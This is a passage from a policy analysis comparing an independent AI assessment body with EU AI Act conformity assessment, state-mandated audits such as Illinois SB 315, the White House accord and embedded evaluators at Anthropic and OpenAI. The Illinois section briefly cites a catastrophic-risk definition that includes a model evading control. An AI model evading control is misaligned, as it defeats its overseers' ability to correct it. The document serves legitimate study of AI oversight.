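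SB 813's payment clause covers payments from the assessed company but does not make clear whether free credits count as payment, so California's agency will have to decide. The simplest remedy is for a central pool to buy the credits, or for the law to require developers to supply them to any assessor the body appoints.

Money alone also does not keep an auditor from sharing the blind spots of the company it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* warns that this is likely when both rely on the same model. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, presumably to help read the agents' records.

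Suppose, for illustration, that the company's check and the auditor's check each miss 30% of faults. If the misses are unrelated, 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3) get past both checks. If the misses have a correlation *ρ*, the share is 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, more than twice the share when the misses are unrelated. To reduce this correlation, an assessor should use another developer's model for at least part of the work, though this may be difficult when the records are too confidential to send outside the company.

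### Independence from government

An assessor paid with public money also needs protection from the government. The main American example is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that tests new AI models. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the heads of its science and cybersecurity offices.

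The following month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials, who did not want to be named, as saying that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Siegel Singh, co-author of the clearinghouse memo, was among those who spoke up for non-partisan experts.

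Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director who started in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, before the reported move.

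More money would not make the centre's findings more credible if the White House could decide which ones to release. A company has an interest only in a more lenient report on itself, while a government may want a lenient report on a company it favours and a harsh one on a company that has criticised it. The draft Great American AI Act could extend this political pressure to private verifiers, because it would let a federal centre with CAISSI's former name license them. An official who could suspend a licence would have influence even over assessors who never received public money.

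Garcia and Siegel Singh address this problem in the clearinghouse memo. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they would leave the assessments to private auditors under government oversight. That helps, but officials would still run the clearinghouse that assigns the work. Assigning auditors at random would protect them better than having an official choose, even one meant to be neutral.

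Anthropic's framework also suggests limiting what the agency may do with a result. The agency should act only on listed violations, treat developers consistently and perhaps have to ask a court for any penalty, according to the framework. An independent body should also have a budget fixed for several years and leaders who can be dismissed only for a stated cause. Its reports should become public automatically after a set period, with narrow exceptions for security, so that someone has to sign a decision to suppress one.

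Stan notes that the European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. A panel of that size is harder to pressure than a single director, but it still depends on officials to act on its advice.

### Independent, but asking the wrong question

Better payment rules cannot fix an assessment that examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people.

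The Center cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of a scope that seems too narrow to change what employers do. An auditor drawn by lot and paid from a pool would still calculate the same impact ratios and would have no duty to check whether the tool rejects people with disabilities or whether recruiters ever look at the applicants it ranks last. The employer could publish an honest report from an independent auditor and use it to deflect complaints about either problem.

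The body that assigns the assessor should therefore also set the scope of the assessment, using its published criteria and the complaints it has upheld. The company could ask for extra tests at its own expense but should not be able to remove any.

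## How the body differs from conformity assessment

A conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is a procedure, while an independent body is an institution. Such a body could in principle carry out the assessment, as notified bodies do for some systems. But the assessment covers less than an independent body would under most proposals, and no outsider takes part for most of the uses the Act lists. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, will assess its own tool and will not have to use an outside assessor, whether drawn by lot or chosen by the company.

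### Which systems need an assessment

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. These include any AI system that is a product covered by EU safety law (such as a medical device or a lift), or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside assessment of the product.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The employment area covers recruitment software and tools that allocate tasks, monitor staff or help decide on promotion and dismissal.

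A provider may decide for itself that its system is exempt even though Annex III lists the use, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but a tool that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. The provider must document its decision and register the system.

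The product rule has some odd results. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) matches the Act's procedures to every type of product it covers, and notes that most of these product laws are older than the Act and were written without AI in mind. The medical devices law, for example, exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even those classed as dangerous. AI that serves as a safety component in such a device therefore falls outside all the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, which accredits assessors and would gain from more outside assessment, but anyone can check this gap by reading the two laws together.

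### What the provider must show

A provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must give deployers instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale.

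Many of the AI Act's requirements are open-ended. The 2021 draft required training data to be free of errors. Mökander, Axente and colleagues considered this unrealistic in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021). The final Act added "to the best extent possible", which is more realistic but makes it harder to show that a provider has failed to comply. The developer of a hiring tool must look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against it, but the Act does not set an impact ratio below which the tool fails.

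Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal note on the Act, explains that following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. An authority that disagrees would then have to show what is wrong.

The standards are late, and partly for that reason the European Union's amendment of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the start of the rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment calls for standards and guidance to be ready "in due time" but sets no deadline for the main standards.

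Systems already on sale when the rules start will largely be exempt. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline may keep selling that model without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. Most software companies will want to update their products sooner than that, but the rule gives them a reason to delay a redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer.

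### When an outsider takes part

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider uses a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. Nobody else has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The procedure covers systems for recruitment, worker management, exam grading, credit scoring and assisting judges.

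The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Because the standards are late, a facial recognition company has to use a notified body, while a hiring software company decides for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

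Public authorities do some of these assessments. If the police, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. The Digital Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that need an outside check and are supervised by its AI Office. These arrangements are the closest the Act comes to the public certifying bodies that the European Parliament requested in 2020, though they cover far fewer systems.

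AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, with the Act's requirements added. This procedure does not always require a notified body. The Digital Omnibus confirms that manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law gives them that choice.

### Who the notified bodies are

A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design or market high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. It needs competent staff and must keep what it learns confidential. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that an authority in each country verifies and designates the bodies, then informs the Commission and the other member states. Each designation covers only certain products and technologies, so a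 body competent in medical imaging cannot automatically assess facial recognition.

These rules are stricter than California's rules for registered auditors because a notified body must prove its competence before it starts work. But the provider still chooses and pays the body, except where a public authority does the assessment. The body therefore has much the same incentive to be lenient as other assessors who depend on their clients.

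Probably very few bodies, if any, had been designated under the Act by late 2026, though the exact number is unclear. In May 2026 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. It had already warned that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB's members have an interest in more time and simpler procedures, but the Digital Omnibus also acknowledges that countries were slow to set up their systems.

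Bodies that already assess regulated products may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission expires in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply. A body that relies on it will therefore need a full designation just as demand from manufacturers is likely to rise.

### What the certificate says and what follows it

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the provider must give it full access to the training and test data. The body can also run its own tests and, on request, examine the trained model and its parameters. New York's bias auditors typically get much shallower access.

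The certificate records the provider, the system, the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. It lasts up to four years for a use in Annex III and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. The body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw it, and the provider can appeal. If the body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

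When a provider assesses its own hiring tool, the tool gets no certificate, so there is no expiry date. The tool carries the same CE mark as a system that a notified body examined, but without the body's identification number beside it. An employer who does not know this difference could easily assume that an outsider had tested the tool.

After the sale, the provider must collect information about how the system performs and correct any problems. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count, even if nobody is injured. But the provider has to notice the discrimination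 before it can report it, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

Notified bodies return for periodic audits and may test the system again. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control has no equivalent. If the developer of a hiring tool stopped testing it for bias after launch, probably nobody outside the company would find out unless an authority investigated.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. As in Malta, much depends on what the provider wrote at the start, because changes it planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that described monthly retraining in its first documents may be able to retrain the model for years without another assessment.

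### Six points of comparison

The proposals for an independent body vary, so the right-hand column of the table describes a range.

| | Conformity assessment under the AI Act | An independent body |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Legal requirements, with details from technical standards | Law, ethical criteria or both |
| Timing | Before sale and after a substantial modification, with monitoring by the provider | Before use, at intervals and after complaints |
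| Design or use | Mainly the design, judged against its intended purpose | Design, use, the organisation or all of them |
| Who takes part | The provider and sometimes a notified body | Outside assessors and, in some proposals, unions and civil society |
| Complaints | Go to a market surveillance authority, separately from the assessment | Go to the body itself in some proposals |
| Consequences of failure | No legal sale, and possible withdrawal and fines | Loss of a certificate, unless a law gives the body more power |

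For people affected by AI, the most important difference is probably between how a system is designed and how it is used. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that predicts which teenagers may reoffend, so that they can get therapeutic help. In practice, its scores also affect the teenagers' access to benefits and education. The provider may have assessed the system carefully for directing therapeutic help without considering these other uses.

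The final Act deals with part of this problem. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. An ordinary private employer does not have to, though it must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the hiring tool. Nobody assesses the employer's plans in advance. An independent body with a remit over use could ask the employer how it will treat the applicants ranked last.

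Workers also have little part in the procedure. An employer must inform staff and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, but the Act does not require their consent. Article 2 does allow member states to adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A country could apparently use this freedom to require an independent body to assess how employers use such systems, even if the provider had already assessed the product. That body's work would supplement EU law.

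The Act has a clear advantage in enforcement, because an authority can order a provider to take an unsafe system off the market. But that power is of little use if only the provider assesses the system and it finds nothing wrong.

### Is self-assessment enough?

Smuha and colleagues found the 2021 draft too weak to protect fundamental rights. A provider may be able to measure whether a braking system works, but a decision that interferes with someone's rights must be necessary and proportionate, which requires weighing one person's interests against another's. They doubted that the average provider, which has a commercial interest in the result, has the expertise or legitimacy to do this. They wanted the EU to consider extending independent pre-use checks beyond biometric systems. The final Act added complaint rights and assessments by some deployers, but it kept internal control for the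 other seven areas.

The main precedent Smuha and colleagues cite is the PIP scandal, in which a French company sold more than 400,000 CE-marked breast implants made with cheap industrial silicone. They argue that if fraud could go undetected for years under a system with notified bodies, self-assessment deserves even less trust. This is a fair argument against self-assessment, but it also weakens the case for their remedy, because an outside body had assessed PIP's implants. An outside assessor helps only if it examines what the company actually makes and the company cannot prepare for every visit.

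According to Mökander and colleagues, the Commission defended internal control on the practical grounds that the provider is best placed to intervene early in development and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to emerge. The shortage of notified bodies suggests that the Commission was right about expertise. If every hiring tool had needed assessment by a notified body in 2026, providers would have found almost none available.

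Defenders of the product-safety approach can also argue that it is clearer and easier to enforce than an ethical assessment, because a provider can find its duties in numbered articles and an authority can fine it for breaking them. But this argument depends on standards that are not ready yet. The Act itself sets no numerical limit on bias, so until the standards are ready, an independent body that published one would give developers clearer guidance.

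Cost is the other main argument. The Digital Omnibus contains several measures to avoid duplicate assessments, such as letting bodies apply once for designation under several laws and allowing the Commission to waive AI requirements where a product law protects people equally well. This makes sense for a company whose AI-based scanner already goes through a notified body, because a second, ethical examination would cover much of the same evidence and delay a useful product. But a hiring tool has no outside assessment to duplicate, so an independent body's check would be the first by anyone other than the seller.

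Whether that check would be worth its cost depends on how well providers check themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 hiring tools are due to go on sale and 100 have a serious fault. Providers find and repair half of these, leaving 50. An outside assessor then examines all 500 tools at 50,000 each and catches 70% of the remaining faults. If each fault would have caused 200 applicants a year to be wrongly rejected, the results are as follows.

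| | Providers find 50% of faults | Providers find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tools left after self-assessment | 50 | 10 |
| Faults the outside assessor catches | 35 | 7 |
| Wrongful rejections prevented in a year | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| Cost of outside assessment | 25 million | 25 million |
| Cost per wrongful rejection prevented | about 3,600 | about 17,900 |

The first figure seems a reasonable trade-off for preventing an unfair rejection, but the second is much harder to justify. Nobody knows which column is more accurate, because providers do not have to publish how they did their assessments.

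Mökander and colleagues suggest two changes that would help show how good providers' self-assessments are. Providers could be required to publish the assessment, including their design trade-offs, and independent third parties could audit some providers' quality management systems without a fixed schedule. An authority that examined a randomly chosen fifth of the tools in the example would spend 5 million. It would find fewer faults than if it examined every tool, but it would learn how good the self-assessments are, and every provider would know that it might be examined. This seems a better first step than sending every tool to a notified body that does not yet exist.

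### An authority for ethics auditors

Most AI systems are not high-risk, so they need no conformity assessment. The Act encourages their providers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Mökander and colleagues worried that companies would choose whichever principles justified what they already did, or make ethical claims they could not support. They therefore proposed an independent entity that would authorise organisations to carry out ethics-based audits, which would check whether a provider follows its own code.

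The arrangement would copy the one for high-risk systems, in which a public authority approves notified bodies, which then examine providers. For example, if a video app promised not to keep children watching late at night, an authorised auditor could examine its recommendation system and usage records. Mökander and colleagues argue that such a check can be compulsory even though the code is voluntary, because the company chose to make the promise.

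The proposal would work well against false claims but less well against low ambitions, because a company that promises little can easily keep its word. If publishing a code led to a compulsory audit, some companies would also write vaguer codes or drop them. The entity would therefore need to set some minimum content for codes, so it would be writing ethical criteria as well as approving auditors. The final Act encourages codes with measurable objectives but does not create such an entity.

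### Access for civil society

Hartmann and colleagues would let people whom providers neither choose nor pay examine AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for AI systems. Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers, campaign groups and journalists should at least be able to enter data into high-risk systems and observe the results. Approved investigators, including some campaign groups and journalists, would get deeper access. They also want public funding and legal protection for this work. AlgorithmWatch, for example, had to end a study of Instagram that used data donated by volunteers after Facebook objected that the study broke the platform's terms.

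Outsiders have found important faults even with limited access. *Gender Shades* tested commercial facial recognition services with the same access as any customer and found that they performed worst on darker-skinned women. Several companies then improved their products. The American standards agency's regular test of such products had not measured differences between demographic groups. A conformity assessment against a standard with the same omission would also have missed the problem, which is a good reason not to rely only on assessors who follow standards.

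With this kind of access, a trade union could use invented CVs to run Quiniou's test on a hiring tool. The union would learn whether a surname affects the score, but not how many real applicants the tool has wronged. Hartmann and colleagues also note the difficulty that nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

The Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only if no other party gets access to the data. This protects applicants' privacy, though it could stop an outside group from repeating the provider's test on the same records.

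Hartmann and colleagues accept that outside groups may lack technical skill, reveal trade secrets or choose whichever measure shows harm. They reply that other researchers could quickly check a result, and that civil society groups would not want to damage their own reputations. The second reply is too generous, since a campaign group can gain attention and donations from an alarming result. Checking by other researchers is a better safeguard, but they would need the same access to the same version of the system.

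Access alone also does not oblige anyone to act. A provider could ignore a union's findings about its hiring tool, and an overworked authority could take months to consider them. An independent body could treat a well-documented outside finding as grounds for retesting a certified tool and set a deadline for publishing the result.

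## How the body differs from external audit

An external audit can cover matters that the EU's conformity assessment leaves out. Whoever commissions it can ask about a hiring tool's design, the employer's use of it or the developer's whole safety programme. But the auditor's work ends with the delivery of a report to whoever commissioned or required it. That report assesses something against set criteria, either at one time or over a stated period.

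An independent body remains in place after it certifies a system. Its members can change the criteria if they prove wrong, its staff remember earlier cases, and an applicant rejected by a certified system can write to it. An audit firm also has staff and can receive complaints, but its partners don't represent anyone. An applicant who complains is not the firm's client, and the firm usually has no duty to answer her. Its contract may also forbid it to discuss the client.

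American legislators and AI companies have so far mostly chosen audits. New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring tools, and newer legal duties and company promises apply to developers of the most capable models.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year.

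The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition would not cover a model that marked down every woman who applied for a job in Illinois.

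The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and must describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. The auditor must describe its method and the information it reviewed, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

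The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for secrets that someone might try to steal, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

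The full report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

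A bigger weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no acceptable level of risk for any of them. A developer that carefully follows a lax framework could therefore get a better report than a developer that sometimes breaks a strict one. The duty to have a framework also begins on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors may have only a few months of compliance to examine.

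The audit includes no process for complaints. Members of the public can separately report a "critical safety incident" to the state, which is not required to review the report. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

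### The White House accord

An accord with the White House will bring in auditors sooner, but nobody can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the Trump administration on 29 September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to monitor their models, keep strong internal controls, have outsiders assess them, and let an independent committee of the board review progress. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Duball reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism.

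The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some in December with the government's AI task force. It lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

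Auditors need criteria, but the companies will hire them a month before the standards are due. An auditor could help write the standards in that time, but it would then be examining its own work.

Desai also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. OpenAI's first step, for example, is a set of pilots with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company presents them as living up to the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. One of the pilots lasts six weeks and covers only some of OpenAI's tests, while another company could presumably meet the same commitment with a year-long audit of all its controls.

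### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The "embedded" researchers in those pilots work inside the company and see some of its systems in operation, so they resemble a standing body more than an ordinary auditor does. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for such a team, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the private material and has them publish evidence and conclusions. It began with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

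Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

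METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much such redactions can matter. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement.

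METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they can't learn from most audit reports, but they still have to take METR's reasoning on trust.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Apollo and Transluce have published more of their terms, in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

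| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
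| Publication | METR's own reports, with no company veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers told NPR that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and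 that they can ask to talk to more people.

The rules on conversations with employees could do the most damage. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who wants to report a skipped test would have to let the company know first. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

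Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Other auditors could copy this safeguard. Transluce's complete findings will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is meant to be independent but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Critics also doubt the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR itself disclosed the ties, and noted that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. Almost any assessor would have such ties, because few people understand these models and many of those people know one another. An independent body would have to recruit from the same people.

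The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR keeps its access only as long as Anthropic consents.

### Anthropic's proposal to make evaluation compulsory

Anthropic and Amodei have asked governments to make some of this compulsory. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research.

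Each developer would have to publish regular risk reports, at least every six months according to The Decoder. At least one independent evaluator without financial ties to the developer would then publish a review of those reports and the tests behind them. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

This would be more demanding than the Illinois audit. An evaluator would consider whether the developer's tests support its conclusions, while an Illinois auditor mainly considers whether the developer followed its own framework. A bad review could also lead an authority to stop a release, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would make it harder for developers to pick the most lenient one. But the proposal still gives no role to people affected by AI. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how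 governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Three ways to combine a body with audits

A legislature can use both a standing body and audits. The body could approve the auditors, commission the audits or review the reports.

Approving auditors is probably the cheapest option, because the body would deal with perhaps twenty firms instead of thousands of AI systems. It could also require those firms to use common methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. But approval may show little about any one audit, because the client still picks the auditor and writes the brief. Buyers may also mistake the auditor's approval for the body's endorsement of the product. If the body approves too few firms, clients will have to wait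 for audits.

A body that commissions audits chooses the auditor, sets the questions and receives the report, while the audited companies pay through a levy. This removes most of the influence a company has over an auditor it hires itself, and lets the body ask about problems that complaints have revealed. But the body needs staff who can write a good brief, and it shares the blame for a bad audit. Auditors may also come to depend on the body. If three firms get all their work from it, they may start to report what they think it wants to hear.

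Reviewing finished reports lets companies keep their auditors and the body concentrate on doubtful cases. New York's experience suggests that a second review can be very useful, since the State Comptroller found many potential violations that the city had missed. But the reviewer needs the full report and the auditor's working papers, and Illinois officials have no clear right to either. A review also comes late, perhaps after the developer has replaced the version the auditor examined. A body without technical staff might only check that the report includes every required heading.

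Suppose 20 of 100 audited systems have a serious fault. The auditors find 12 of the faults but play down three to please clients, so readers of their reports learn of nine.

- If the body approves only good auditors, they might find 16. If they still play down a quarter of what they find, readers learn of 12.
- If the body commissions the audits from the original auditors and they stop playing faults down, readers also learn of 12.
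- If the body reviews the original reports, it could at best recover the three that the auditors played down, which again makes 12.
- If the body both approves and commissions, readers learn of 16.

The methods therefore work better together, because one improves the auditors' skill and another their honesty. Even then, four faults remain that no auditor found, and the people affected may notice some of them first.

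### Shift allocation in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse operator uses software to offer shifts to 600 workers. Anyone who has accepted at least 80% of their last 20 offers gets first choice of the next week's shifts. Ninety of the workers look after a child or a parent and cannot work evenings, and their union complains that the software penalises them.

The union has a point. If 6 of a carer's 20 offers are for evening shifts and she accepts all the others, her score is 14 out of 20, or 70%. She then has to choose after most of her colleagues, when mainly evening shifts are left. If 12 of her next 20 offers are for evenings, her score drops to 40%. The software works as its designers intended, and the code contains no reference to carers.

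In the EU, software that allocates work according to people's behaviour is generally high-risk, so its provider will have to carry out its own conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply. The provider might test carefully for bias between men and women and still miss the problem, because it has no data on carers and does not know how many evening shifts this warehouse needs.

Next, suppose that the operator hires an external auditor to check whether the software follows its documented rules and treats men and women alike. Half the workers are women, and 60 of the 90 carers are women. If 80% of the other workers get first choice but only 10% of carers do, the figures are:

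- Women: 240 × 80% + 60 × 10% = 198 out of 300, or 66%.
- Men: 270 × 80% + 30 × 10% = 219 out of 300, or 73%.

The impact ratio for women is 66 divided by 73, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 rule of thumb. For carers compared with everyone else, it is 10 divided by 80, or 0.125. The auditor would correctly report that the software passed, even though carers would still choose last. Even an auditor who thought to check carers could not have calculated their ratio from the personnel files, which do not record who is a carer.

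An independent body would start from the union's complaint. It could get six months of offers and acceptances from the operator and ask carers to identify themselves to the investigator in confidence. It should also hear the operator, who may need reliable staff in the evening because the lorries leave then.

Other workers have an interest too. If the warehouse's 600 workers split 900 evening shifts a week equally, each works 1.5. If the 90 carers work none, everyone else has to work almost 1.8, or about one more evening a month. Whether that is fair is not a technical question, which is one reason to include workers among the people who decide it.

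The body might decide that the score should ignore offers outside the hours a worker has declared available. A carer who accepted all 14 daytime offers would then score 100%. The operator could still reward reliability, because a carer who turned down three of them would score 79% and lose first choice. The body could also have the operator recalculate everyone's score and ask the provider to warn other warehouses.

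The body can order these changes only if a law gives it that power or the operator has agreed to accept its decisions, for example in the contract for certified software. Otherwise it can suspend the certificate, if there is one, and publish what it found.

| | What it would examine | Whom it would hear | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | The software's design, documents and tests, judged against its intended purpose | The provider's own staff | The design, before sale |
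| External audit | Whatever is in the brief, such as first-choice rates for men and women | The operator, and anyone the auditor chooses to interview | Nothing directly, though the operator may follow the recommendations |
| Independent body with a complaints function | The software, the 80% rule and its effect on carers | The union, carers, other workers, the operator and the provider | The rule and past scores, if it has the power, and otherwise the certificate |

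### Whether audits would be enough

An opponent of standing bodies could reply that the warehouse only needed a better audit brief. If the operator had asked about carers, an ordinary auditor could have surveyed the workers and found the problem within weeks, without a board or hearings. A standing body has to pay its staff even in a year with few complaints. Even California's register of auditors, which will not examine any AI systems, may cost millions of dollars a year. Companies would also have to deal with one more institution, and might have to wait for it.

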